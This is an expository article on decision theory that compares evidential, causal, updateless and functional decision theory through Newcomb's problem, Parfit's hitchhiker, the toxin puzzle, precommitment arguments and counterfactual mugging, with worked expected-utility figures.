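# Precommitment and Updatelessness in Updateless and Functional Decision Theory

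## Decision problems, predictors and the two standard theories

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choice will bring about. An agent is anything with options, beliefs and preferences, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Competing versions of the theory agree about most everyday choices, but they disagree when someone else can predict what the agent will do, or when a second agent reasons exactly as the first does. Two recent proposals grew out of such cases. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, set out functional decision theory (FDT) in *Functional Decision Theory*. Roughly, an agent that follows either theory acts as it would have bound itself to act if given the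 chance beforehand. Both proposals depart from two older theories, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), and are hard to understand without them.

### Expected utility, updating and policies

An *action* is what the agent does on one occasion. The *outcome* depends partly on the action and partly on the state of the world, which the agent may not know. A *utility* is a number that represents how much the agent wants an outcome. The *expected utility* of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. EDT and CDT both recommend the action with the highest expected utility, but they use different probabilities to calculate it.

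A walker must choose whether to carry an umbrella or leave it at home. Carrying it is a nuisance but keeps her dry, and has a utility of 7 for her whatever the weather. Leaving it has a utility of 10 on a dry day and 0 in the rain. Before she sets out, she can look at a barometer, which reads either low or high. Her *prior*, meaning the probabilities she holds before she looks, is 30% for rain with a low reading, 10% for rain with a high one, 20% for a dry day with a low reading and 40% for a dry day with a high one. Her prior probability of rain is therefore 40%. If she had to choose without looking, she would carry the umbrella, because leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is less than 7.

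Suppose she looks and the reading is high. She drops the possibilities that the reading rules out, which leaves 10% for rain and 40% for a dry day, and scales these up to 20% and 80% so that they sum to 100%. This step is Bayesian *updating*, or conditioning on what one has observed. The expected utility of leaving the umbrella is now 8, so she leaves it. If the reading had been low, the probability of rain would have been 60% and the expected utility of leaving the umbrella would have been 4, so she would have carried it.

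She could also have settled the matter the evening before by deciding what to do for each reading. A complete plan of this sort, which assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, is a *policy*. Two observations and two actions make four policies:

| If the reading is low | If the reading is high | Expected utility by the prior |
|---|---|---|
| carry | carry | 7 |
| carry | leave | 7.5 |
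| leave | carry | 5.5 |
| leave | leave | 6 |

The policy of carrying on after a low reading and leaving after a high one has the highest expected value under the prior, which makes it *ex ante optimal*. The walker arrives at the same policy by looking first and choosing afterwards. Its expected value of 7.5 is the sum of 0.5 × 7 from low readings and 0.5 × 8 from high ones. Her action on a low reading doesn't affect the part from high readings, so she can maximise each part separately. This works as long as nothing in the world responds to the policy itself. Suppose a neighbour can foresee what she would do on a low reading, and rewards or robs her accordingly when the reading is high. What she would do on a low reading then affects her payoff on a high one, and the best policy may contain an action that looks like a mistake once she has seen the reading. A *predictor* is someone, like this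 neighbour, whose act depends on an accurate forecast of what an agent would do.

### Two readings of "if"

The umbrella has no effect on the weather, but some choices do affect the state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass the exam or fail it, so she had better not study. She overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives her a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. The utilities are 1 for studying and passing, −8 for studying and failing, 5 for idling and passing, and −2 for idling and failing. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.1, and idling has one of −0.6.

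So the formula needs the probability of a state *if* the agent takes the action, and that "if" has two readings. On the evidential reading, one asks how probable the state would be on learning that the agent had taken the action. On the causal reading, one asks how probable the action would make it. The two usually go together, but not always. When a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, though the one toss has no influence on the other. EDT uses the evidential reading and CDT the causal one. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, reduce them to two slogans: take the action with the best news value, or take the action with the best causal effect. In symbols, for an agent that has observed *x*:

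- EDT: choose the action *a* that maximises E[U | O = *x*, A = *a*]
- CDT: choose the action *a* that maximises E[U | O = *x*, do(A = *a*)]

E[U] stands for expected utility, O for the observation and A for the action, and the bar means "given that". The operator "do" marks an action set by intervention rather than one learned about. Both formulas condition on the observation in the same way, so an agent that follows either theory updates on what it has seen before it compares its options.

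### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that divides the two theories most sharply, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this and cares only about money, so dollars can stand for utility.

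| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent following EDT treats its choice as evidence about what is in the opaque box. Given one-boxing, the box is full with probability 0.99, and the expected utility is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given two-boxing, the box is full with probability 0.01, and the expected utility is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) gives the two expected utilities for any accuracy R as R × $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000 for two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher value whenever R exceeds 0.5005.

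An agent following CDT reasons that its choice has no effect on what the opaque box already contains. If the box is full with probability *p*, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. This $1,000 advantage doesn't depend on *p* or on the predictor's accuracy. Two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing, meaning that it does better in every possible state.

Schwarz gives an argument for taking both boxes in which a friend has seen inside the opaque box and wants you to get as much money as possible. The friend will advise you to take both whether the opaque box is empty or full. Since you know this advice before you hear it, you may as well follow it. One-boxers answer that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars, while nearly everyone who takes two leaves with a thousand. Schwarz's two-boxer replies that business-class passengers are richer than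 those in economy, but nobody gets rich by flying business class. On this view, the one-boxers did well because they faced a full box, and each of them would have left with $1,000 more by taking both.

Philosophers are divided on whether to take one box or two. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39% of 1,071 respondents favored two boxes, 31% favored one, and another 31% gave some other answer. Decision theorists favored two boxes much more strongly, by 73% to 21% among 48 respondents, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown of the same survey.

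Part of the disagreement may come from vagueness about how the predictor works, and Neal's paper is most useful on this point. The EDT calculation is sound only if the 99% figure still applies once the agent has taken into account everything it knows about itself. Neal discusses a philosophy graduate student whom the predictor has asked only whether she studies philosophy. If she knows that philosophy students nearly always two-box, she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty, and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. Her case resembles the variant in which both boxes are transparent, where EDT and CDT both recommend taking both. Neal thinks that real predictors could reach moderate accuracy from statistics about groups of people, and that two-boxing is right when they do. Near-perfect accuracy, he argues, would require simulating the agent's thoughts. On a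 functionalist view of consciousness, the simulation would be conscious too, so an agent who is deliberating cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation. If it is the simulation, its choice does cause the box to be full or empty, and CDT also favours taking one box. The argument is ingenious, but it makes CDT's recommendation depend on whether the agent thinks it might be a simulation.

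### The prisoner's dilemma between twins

The same conflict can arise without a forecast. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two agents sit in separate rooms and each must cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The agents know that they reason alike, step for step, and they have the same options, payoffs and information.

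An agent following CDT defects, because its choice cannot affect the twin's and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. The twin reasons the same way, so each leaves with $1,000. An agent following EDT cooperates, because its own cooperation is strong evidence that the twin cooperates too. If it is 99% confident that the two choices will match, the expected utility is $990,000 for cooperating and $11,000 for defecting, the same figures as before.

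*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) explains why the match is exact. It describes defecting as taking a visible $1,000 and cooperating as leaving it. Each prisoner gets a million if and only if the other leaves the thousand. In Newcomb's problem, the player gets the million if and only if a predictor expects the player to leave the thousand. The surest way to predict someone is to build a replica, put it in the same situation and watch, and a fellow prisoner who thinks the same way is a replica of sorts. The replica need not be a good one, since the reliability threshold is again 0.5005. Lewis would defect however alike the prisoners were, for the same reason that he would take both boxes. To readers who found Newcomb's problem too outlandish to bother with, he replied that prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life and are Newcomb problems.

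### Setting an action by hand

In both cases, CDT differs from EDT by a single operation on a causal graph. The graph for Newcomb's problem has five nodes, with each arrow running from a cause to its effect. The agent's disposition to take one box or two has arrows to the action and to the prediction. The prediction has an arrow to the contents of the opaque box, and the contents and the action both have arrows to the payout. No arrow links the action and the prediction, which agree because the disposition causes both.

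Suppose that the agent initially thinks its two dispositions equally likely and always acts on the one it has. The opaque box is then full with probability 0.5. Conditioning on one-boxing leaves every arrow in place and treats the action as evidence about the disposition and, through it, the contents, so the probability that the box is full rises to 0.99. An *intervention* removes the arrow into the action, sets the action to "one box", and recomputes only what lies downstream, which here is the payout. The probability that the box is full stays at 0.5. One-boxing then has an expected payout of $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, so under CDT two-boxing again comes out $1,000 ahead. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes interventions in terms of equations. Each variable has an equation that determines its value from its causes, and intervening on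 a variable means deleting its equation and replacing the variable with a constant in the others.

Removing the arrow is sometimes clearly right. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. In Schwarz's version, smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility and cancer subtracts 10, and the probability of cancer is 80% given smoking and 20% given abstaining. EDT assigns an expected utility of −7 to smoking and −2 to abstaining, so it recommends giving up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about one's genes. CDT recommends smoking. Some defenders of EDT reply that the agent can already feel the craving, so smoking gives it no new evidence about the gene. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the versions of EDT that avoid the problem this way also recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

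### Before the prediction

The gene and the predictor play the same role in their respective problems, and an agent following CDT treats them alike when it acts, but not beforehand. Before the predictor makes its forecast, the agent would readily sign a contract forcing it to take one box. Such a step, taken in advance to fix what one will later do, is a *precommitment*. Signing causes the predictor to expect one-boxing. If the predictor reads contracts as accurately as it reads character, then by CDT's own calculation signing raises the agent's expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the same agent would turn down a contract never to smoke, since signing it has no effect on the gene.

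Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem has one variable for the agent's action and another for the decision theory the agent follows. The predictor may detect signs of the theory, so intervening on the theory may change the prediction, while intervening on the action does not. With these payoffs, a population made to follow EDT ends up richer than one made to follow CDT whenever switching from CDT to EDT lowers the probability of a two-boxing prediction by more than 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one.

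Causal decision theorists can accept all of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a position on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, but still irrational to one-box. Someone who failed to prepare for the problem made a mistake earlier, and can now do no better than two-box. The position is consistent, but it leaves the agent wishing it had bound itself to one-box, and then two-boxing because it had not. Parfit's hitchhiker raises the same problem. A traveller is stranded in the desert, and the only driver who passes will give a lift only to someone who will actually pay on arrival. The agent was offered no contract, can no longer sign one, and must act. The question is whether it should now do what it would earlier have bound itself to do.

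## Precommitment, and acting as if one had precommitted

The case of the stranded traveller comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, and Yudkowsky and Soares added figures to it. The driver wants $1,000 to take the traveller to the city, but he can get the money only from a cash machine there. Once they arrive, she cannot make him pay, but she can tell a lie from an honest promise 99% of the time. For him, dying in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Suppose she is equally accurate about honest and dishonest travellers, and drives off alone whenever she thinks he is lying.

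| What he would do in the city | She takes him | She leaves him | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| Keep the money | $0 | −$1,000,000 | −$990,000 |

A traveller who would pay gets the lift with probability 0.99, so his expected result is 0.99 × −$1,000 + 0.01 × −$1,000,000 = −$10,990. A traveller who would not pay gets the lift with probability 0.01, so his expected result is 0.99 × −$1,000,000 = −$990,000. Travellers who would pay do better on average as long as the driver's accuracy exceeds about 0.50025.

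At the cash machine, though, he has already had his lift. CDT recommends keeping the $1,000, because paying would only cause him to lose it. EDT also recommends keeping it, although it recommended the profitable choice in Newcomb's problem. He already knows that the driver took him, so paying would only be evidence that he is $1,000 poorer. If he foresees in the desert that he won't pay, he can't honestly promise to, and the driver nearly always leaves him there.

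### Binding, intending and doing

The hitchhiker could bind himself to pay by giving the driver his bank card and its code before they set off. She could then take the money on arrival, and he would have nothing left to decide. He could instead sincerely intend to pay, and hope that he still intends to when they arrive. Or he could do neither, and be someone who pays at the cash machine because he would have bound himself to pay if he could. Such a person can make the promise honestly, since he expects to keep it. UDT and FDT recommend this third option.

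The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983, separates intending to do something from doing it. A billionaire offers you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable device detects whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money reaches your account in the morning, hours before you would drink. You may keep it whether or not you drink. The rules forbid outside incentives and tricks such as hypnosis.

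You have an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you know at midnight that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink it. It is hard to sincerely intend something you expect to decide against, so it seems that you can't get the million. Someone who acts as she would have bound herself to act can get it. If a day's illness is as bad for her as losing $1,000, binding herself to drink would have been worth $999,000. She therefore expects to drink, which lets her form the intention and get the money. She then has to drink the toxin even though she already has the million. The best result would be to sincerely intend to drink and then unexpectedly change your mind, but nobody can plan on that.

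*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) distinguishes two powers that are both called "binding". An agent with extra options can, whenever it must choose, also pick any complete strategy and go directly to the outcome that strategy would have led to. An agent with extra willpower always does what it has planned. Willpower alone doesn't help an agent that follows CDT or EDT. If the agent plans what its theory will recommend at each step, nothing changes, and if it plans something else and carries the plan out, it is no longer following the theory. Handing over the bank card is an extra option. Kavka's rules remove such options and leave only willpower, so his puzzle is harder to escape than Parfit's.

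### What an agent following CDT would turn itself into

In the desert, an agent that follows CDT would pay up to $979,010 for a way to bind itself, because it expects to lose $10,990 if it can bind itself and $990,000 if it can't. A computer program that can rewrite its own code could go further and replace its decision theory. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) work out what a program that starts with CDT would choose as a replacement. They asked because, if an AI system that started with CDT would fix the theory's faults by itself, its designers wouldn't need to find a better theory first.

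They consider an agent that will play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. At time 1 the agent may rewrite itself. At time 2 someone copies it. At time 3 the original and the copy may each rewrite themselves, and at time 4 they play.

At time 1, CDT recommends rewriting because the copy will inherit any change the agent makes. Changing to cooperation therefore causes both players to cooperate, and the agent gets 2 instead of 1. If the agent misses this chance, CDT recommends at time 3 that it remain a defector, since it can no longer affect the copy. CDT recommended defecting against the twin for the same reason. The agent has the same preferences and decision theory at both times, but its choice can affect the copy's behaviour only at time 1.

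The replacement has the same limitation. When an agent that follows CDT rewrites itself, it will adopt the rule of doing whatever it would have been best, according to CDT, to arrange at that moment. If it rewrites itself on Tuesday and a predictor studies it on Wednesday and fills the boxes accordingly, the rewriting has influenced the forecast, and the new agent takes one box. If the predictor made her forecast on Monday, the rewriting came too late to influence it, and the new agent takes both boxes, however much later it meets them.

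Soares and Fallenstein think this matters because anyone who has kept the agent's original code can use it to predict what the agent will do. In a case they call retro blackmail, a researcher has that code and can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each, unless the agent pays him $100 million to stop it. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The agent knows all this and can rewrite itself after he obtains the code but before he decides. It would do best to become an agent that refuses to pay, because the researcher could predict this change from the original code and would not release the virus.

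An agent following CDT won't make the change. The researcher is studying the old code, and under CDT nothing the agent does now affects what he finds. If he is going to release the virus anyway, an agent that refuses to pay loses $150 million instead of $100 million. Depending on how it models the situation, the agent might even spend $49 million to avoid the change. It also wouldn't have made the change before the researcher got the code, since the code would still have been the original.

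The problem is probably small for humans. Schmied points out in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* that nobody has modelled us closely enough to tell whether we would adopt FDT outright or only bind ourselves from now on. A program can't count on this if other people have its source code.

### The argument from precommitment

Yudkowsky and Soares treat CDT's enthusiasm for binding as evidence against CDT. They make the case with the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor fills the second box if and only if she expects the agent, on seeing both boxes full, to leave the $1,000 behind. In their view this is the hitchhiker over again, since in both someone provides $1,000,000 to those she expects to give up $1,000 afterwards. Many people would nevertheless pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the wording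 misleads them, or that they feel they owe the driver something. For the traveller, their argument from precommitment goes as follows:

1. Given notice in the desert, an agent that follows CDT or EDT would bind itself to pay.
2. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave, predictably, as though one had.
3. So it is rational to pay in the city without having bound oneself.

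In "Functional Decision Theory: A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality", Yudkowsky and Soares argue that precommitting takes foresight and may cost money. An agent that simply acts as it would have precommitted to act gets the same benefit without the foresight or the expense.

Few people would dispute the first premise as long as the notice comes in time, but it covers fewer cases than Yudkowsky and Soares need. Meacham describes a Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes her forecast before the agent is born. CDT would never recommend that this agent bind itself to taking one box, because doing so could not affect the forecast at any point in the agent's life. FDT recommends taking one box here too. To get that result from the argument, one has to ask what the agent would have wanted before it existed, and CDT does not answer that question.

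The second premise is the crucial one. Handing over the card in the desert and paying at the cash machine both cost the traveller $1,000, but only the first gets him a lift, and a causal decision theorist judges whether an act is rational by its consequences. The word "predictably" gives the premise a little support, because predictable payers do get lifts. But the driver made her prediction hours ago, and on the causal view paying now doesn't make it more favourable.

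Yudkowsky and Soares have two further arguments that might fill the gap. The first starts from the view, common among economists, that a fully rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. An agent following EDT expects to be worse off for seeing what is in the boxes when both are transparent. If it sees the contents, it will take both boxes, and because the predictor foresees this with 99% accuracy, it can expect $11,000. If it wore a blindfold, and the predictor knew that it would, it would face the ordinary Newcomb's problem, take one box and expect $990,000. It would therefore pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. An agent following FDT has no use for a blindfold, because after seeing the boxes it acts exactly as it would have bound itself to act beforehand.

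Meacham discusses an even odder example from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Without further information, a bettor should bet on the Yankees every time and can expect to finish $7 ahead. But before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the bettor will win it. An agent following EDT would rather win $2 than $1 and would rather lose $1 than $2, so it bets on the Red Sox whatever the predictor announces, and can expect to finish $7 behind.

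The baseball case is a problem for EDT but not for CDT, since a CDT agent ignores the announcement and keeps betting on the Yankees. The blindfold case is also weaker evidence than it looks. Learning something can't hurt an agent if nobody responds to how the agent would use it. The walker with the barometer was in that position, because her plans had no effect on the weather. When predictors are present, knowledge may leave an agent worse off, and one can blame the predictors for that instead of the theory.

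The other argument is that FDT agents end up with more utility. A parent would be glad to learn that their daughter followed FDT, and it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the other two arguments depend on this one, and that they would happily endorse binding and blindfolds if agents needed them to get more utility. I think they are right about that dependence, but it means the case for FDT depends heavily on how one counts utility.

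Among all the travellers the driver meets, those who would pay lose $10,990 on average and the rest lose $990,000. Among those who reach the city, the ones who pay lose $1,000 and the others lose nothing. Schwarz makes the same complaint in *On Functional Decision Theory* about the claim that FDT agents do better.

### Agents who cannot bind themselves

Some causal decision theorists accept that their theory gives different advice at different times. Yudkowsky and Soares name Simon Burgess and, from a 2015 conversation, James Joyce. On this view, it is rational for an agent to stop using CDT for future problems while still using it in a problem already under way. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve "rational" for procedures that the best theory of choice would tell an agent to keep. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word, since causal decision theorists can explain why the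 advice changes once the forecast has been made.

Binding can be valuable even where there is no predictor. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003), Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that the offers end within a finite time. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she must leave the Garden of Eden. In Meacham's version the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion is worth −10. Eve is sure that taking one piece won't influence what she does about the others, and one piece can't change whether she takes infinitely many. So she takes it, and by the same reasoning she takes every other piece. She finishes with 1 − 10 = −9, when refusing them all would have given her 0.

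Resolving to stop after a million pieces doesn't help Eve if she remains free to change her mind, because after the millionth piece she has the same good reason to take another. If she could bind herself to stop there, she would keep her place in the Garden and eat nearly the whole apple. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve is perfectly rational and that her misfortune comes from being unable to bind herself. They apply the same standard to each choice separately and deny that a sequence of rational choices could be irrational as a whole.

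Meacham generalises this defence into the principle that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He then shows that the principle is awkward for the defence's proponents, who favour CDT. It excuses EDT's losses with transparent boxes and in the baseball bets, since an agent following EDT would bind itself beforehand if it could. But it doesn't excuse CDT's losses when the predictor made her forecast before the agent's birth, because the power to bind makes no difference in that case. Meacham rejects the principle anyway, comparing it to an earlier attempt to excuse a theory's bad results on the grounds that the agent couldn't choose at random.

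In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz objects more directly to the step from binding to acting. He grants that a rational agent with advance notice would bind itself to take one box, and would later take one box. But he denies that it would *decide* to, because binding has made its future self into an automaton that carries out a plan. Likewise, the traveller who gave away his bank card doesn't decide to pay. The rationality of binding implies only that a bound agent will pay, and doesn't establish what an unbound agent should do.

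This seems right about bank cards and contracts, but it is less clear about changes of mind. Suppose the traveller binds himself by coming to believe that one should always act as one would have wished to be bound to act. In the city he weighs his options by that standard and pays. He has deliberated, though not in the way CDT recommends. Schwarz sees this possibility and observes that it leads to a family of unorthodox theories that includes FDT. He replies that nobody can say in general whether becoming such an agent is beneficial.

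To show this, he invents a problem called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but the demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque one only if she thinks you would take *both* boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both boxes here, which gives $1,000 to those who would one-box in the original problem and $1,001,000 to those who would two-box. One can't tell which disposition is worth having without knowing which of the two problems is more common.

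Yudkowsky and Soares would call the demon's game unfair, because it penalises an agent for what it would do in some other problem. Schwarz finds it exactly parallel to Newcomb's Problem. The two differ in that Newcomb's predictor responds to the choice the agent is making, but that doesn't help someone who must decide now which disposition to acquire and will have it in both problems. A commenter on the post objects that people constantly meet others who reward trustworthiness and hardly ever meet Revenge demons. Schwarz answers that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other. Under CDT, a traveller who cares enough about keeping his word will pay the driver.

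Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* examines a case of Arif Ahmed's in which the best plan differs from the best individual choices, although the agent learns nothing between those choices. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing the money, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

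| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet that she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet that she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet that she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Whatever the predictor expected, each plan that includes a bet on her leaves the agent $50 worse off than the plan that reverses both choices. Yet when the time comes to bet, the agent is almost certain that she was right, so it bets on her. Schwarz doesn't think this counts against CDT. In his view, an agent controls only its present act and should treat its later acts as it would treat someone else's. It can't choose a plan that it can foresee itself abandoning.

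The table leaves out the case where the agent binds itself before the forecast. The predictor would then almost certainly foresee the agent's plan, so the best plan would be to take one box and bet that she was right, for a payoff of about $125. An agent that wants to act as if it had precommitted must therefore also settle *when* it would have done so, because binding before the forecast and binding after it lead to opposite bets.

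### Acts, policies and commitments

The two sides may be answering different questions. In a comment on Schmied's essay, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran distinguishes the question of which act is rational from that of which decision algorithm is rational. He suggests that CDT is right about acts and FDT about algorithms. Newcomb's problem shows that the best algorithm need not produce the best acts. He compares the distinction to the dispute between act utilitarians, who judge each act by its results, and rule utilitarians, who judge the rules that people follow. On this view, the traveller was right to become someone who pays, even though his payment is irrational.

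This may well describe how philosophers use the word "rational", but it treats the traveller's current beliefs and options at the cash machine as a complete decision problem and ignores how he got there. One can instead define a decision problem as a set-up for testing a decision procedure. The procedure may run more than once, since the driver in effect runs it when she works out what the traveller would do in the city. What he would do there helps to determine whether he gets there, and a traveller who would keep his money arrives one time in a hundred. If a procedure's score is its average result over the whole set-up, the procedure that pays scores highest, and the choice in the city is not evaluated separately.

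A causal decision theorist can reply that the policy question was always about this average. Another drawback of the definition is that taking the average requires a prior over the whole set-up, whereas CDT and EDT need only the agent's present beliefs and, for CDT, some causal knowledge.

A better reason to resist the division is that shared purposes make a person's decisions those of a single agent. In the desert, the traveller would pay up to $979,010 to restrain himself in the city, where he would then pay almost $1,000 to escape the restraint. He wants the same things throughout, yet he spends money to thwart his own choices. This would be unsurprising between two people, but it is odd advice for one. Schwarz would say that, for the purposes of choice, the later traveller is like another person. Much of the disagreement about the second premise is over whether that is right.

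Schmied offers a way to accept the behaviour without the theory. Schmied proposes that writers on LessWrong, the web forum where Dai first presented UDT, have been studying commitment rather than rational choice. Everyone agrees that one should sometimes bind oneself in advance. So one should make a single "great commitment", as soon as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have bound oneself to do. In the city, the traveller still thinks that paying is the worse act, but he pays out of something like loyalty to his past self. He need not believe that he can influence the driver's earlier forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares's traveller, by contrast, pays because he thinks that paying is rational. Schmied argues that loyalty of this kind is psychologically possible, and applies the idea even to MacAskill's Bomb case, where it requires a painful death.

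According to Schmied, the great commitment is good by definition. That is true only because the definition leaves open what the commitment covers, and working that out is the very problem UDT and FDT were meant to solve. Schmied also admits to preferring the LessWrong view, and doubts that anyone can avoid its metaphysical questions forever.

Philosophers had defended similar ideas well before UDT and FDT. David Gauthier, whom Soares and Fallenstein credit as a forerunner, argued in the 1990s for choosing among whole policies. Edward McClennen's theory of "resolute choice" holds, in Schmied's summary, that it is rational to follow through on a plan even when a step in it has become harmful. However, the theory applies only to plans the agent has actually made. Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory is closer to UDT and FDT because it tells agents to do what they *would* have bound themselves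 to do. Schmied thinks its recommendations match FDT's apart from the treatment of counterfactuals.

An actual commitment is also made at a particular time. Another commenter on Schmied's essay points out that an agent deciding by its present theory would agree to disregard only what it learns after committing, and would keep using what it already knows, as in the Tuesday problem. UDT removes this dependence on timing by having the agent evaluate its policies by a prior, whether or not it ever had a chance to commit.

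## How updateless decision theory treats an observation

A traveller who updates on reaching the cash machine stops considering what happens in the desert and counts only what can still happen in the city. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) describes an agent that doesn't update in this way. It uses its observation to identify which of its choices it is now making, but it still cares about every world it started with. The post doesn't yet use the name "updateless decision theory", as *Timeline of decision theory* notes, but it contains the version that Dai later called UDT1.

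### A program that chooses its own output

Dai asks the reader to imagine being a computer program, S. The program receives an input X, a string of bits holding all its memories and everything its sensors have recorded, and must return an output Y. It can read its own source code. To decide, it must work out what would follow if S returned Y on input X instead of another output, Z.

Most directly, any program that calls S with input X would get Y back. The choice of Y also has consequences for programs that never call S. If another routine always returns the same output as S, or just the first bit of that output, then the choice of Y fixes what that routine returns on X. A predictor who works out what S would do is running a routine of this sort, and so is a twin.

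Dai treats the physical world as a program too. This program calls S as a subroutine wherever the agent acts, and what happens next depends on what S returns. An agent that isn't sure which world it lives in has a list of candidate programs, P1, P2 and so on. A program's *execution history* is the record of everything that happens when it runs. The agent's utility function assigns a number to each combination of histories, one for each program on the list.

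S can't always work out how these programs would run. Dai therefore gives it a subroutine, the "mathematical intuition", which takes a possible output and returns probabilities for the histories that would result. S then returns the output with the highest expected utility. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes this rule as a formula, in which the sum runs over every combination of histories:

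EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X | the input that the algorithm has received |
| Y | an output it could return |
| E | a combination of execution histories, one for each program |
| M(X, Y, E) | the mathematical intuition: the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on input X |
| U(E) | the utility of that combination |
| EU_X(Y) | the expected utility of returning Y on input X |

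For any given X and Y, the values of M sum to 1. The algorithm calculates EU_X(Y) for every output available to it and returns the best one. (Dai's 2010 revision, UDT1.1, chooses a whole policy instead.)

The formula has no separate term for how probable each world is. Dai explains that if the agent's preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in another, they reduce to a probability for each program and a utility for each history. With two programs, U(E) is then *w*₁ × *u*(E1) + *w*₂ × *u*(E2). The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the agent's prior. They are part of the utility function, which is fixed before S receives its input, so S's observations can't change them. The input appears only in M, where it identifies the calls to S whose result the agent is choosing.

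Some programs on the list may not depend on S's output for input X. They add the same amount to the expected utility of every option, so S can ignore them when choosing. But S leaves their probabilities unchanged, whereas the walker set some probabilities to zero and scaled up the rest when she read the barometer.

### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), a few months older than Dai's proposal, describes the case that best shows the difference. An honest and very accurate predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands one way, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands the other way, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over the $100 when asked. Omega tells you all this, says that the coin has landed on the losing side, and asks for the money. The losing side is tails in Nesov's version and heads in Dai's. The dollar amounts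 here follow Dai, whose program also starts the agent with $100.

| What S returns when asked | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Expected balance by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

If utility is money and Omega never errs, the expected value of paying is $4,950 higher than that of refusing. The starting balance adds $100 to every cell of the table, so it doesn't affect the difference. Nesov leaves it out and gets $4,950 for paying and $0 for refusing.

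An agent that updates on heads sets the probability of tails to zero. Only the first column of balances then counts, and refusing is better there by $100, so CDT and EDT both recommend refusing. UDT1 continues to give heads and tails a weight of one half each. It uses the input "heads" to identify its decision as how to answer Omega's request, and both columns depend on that answer.

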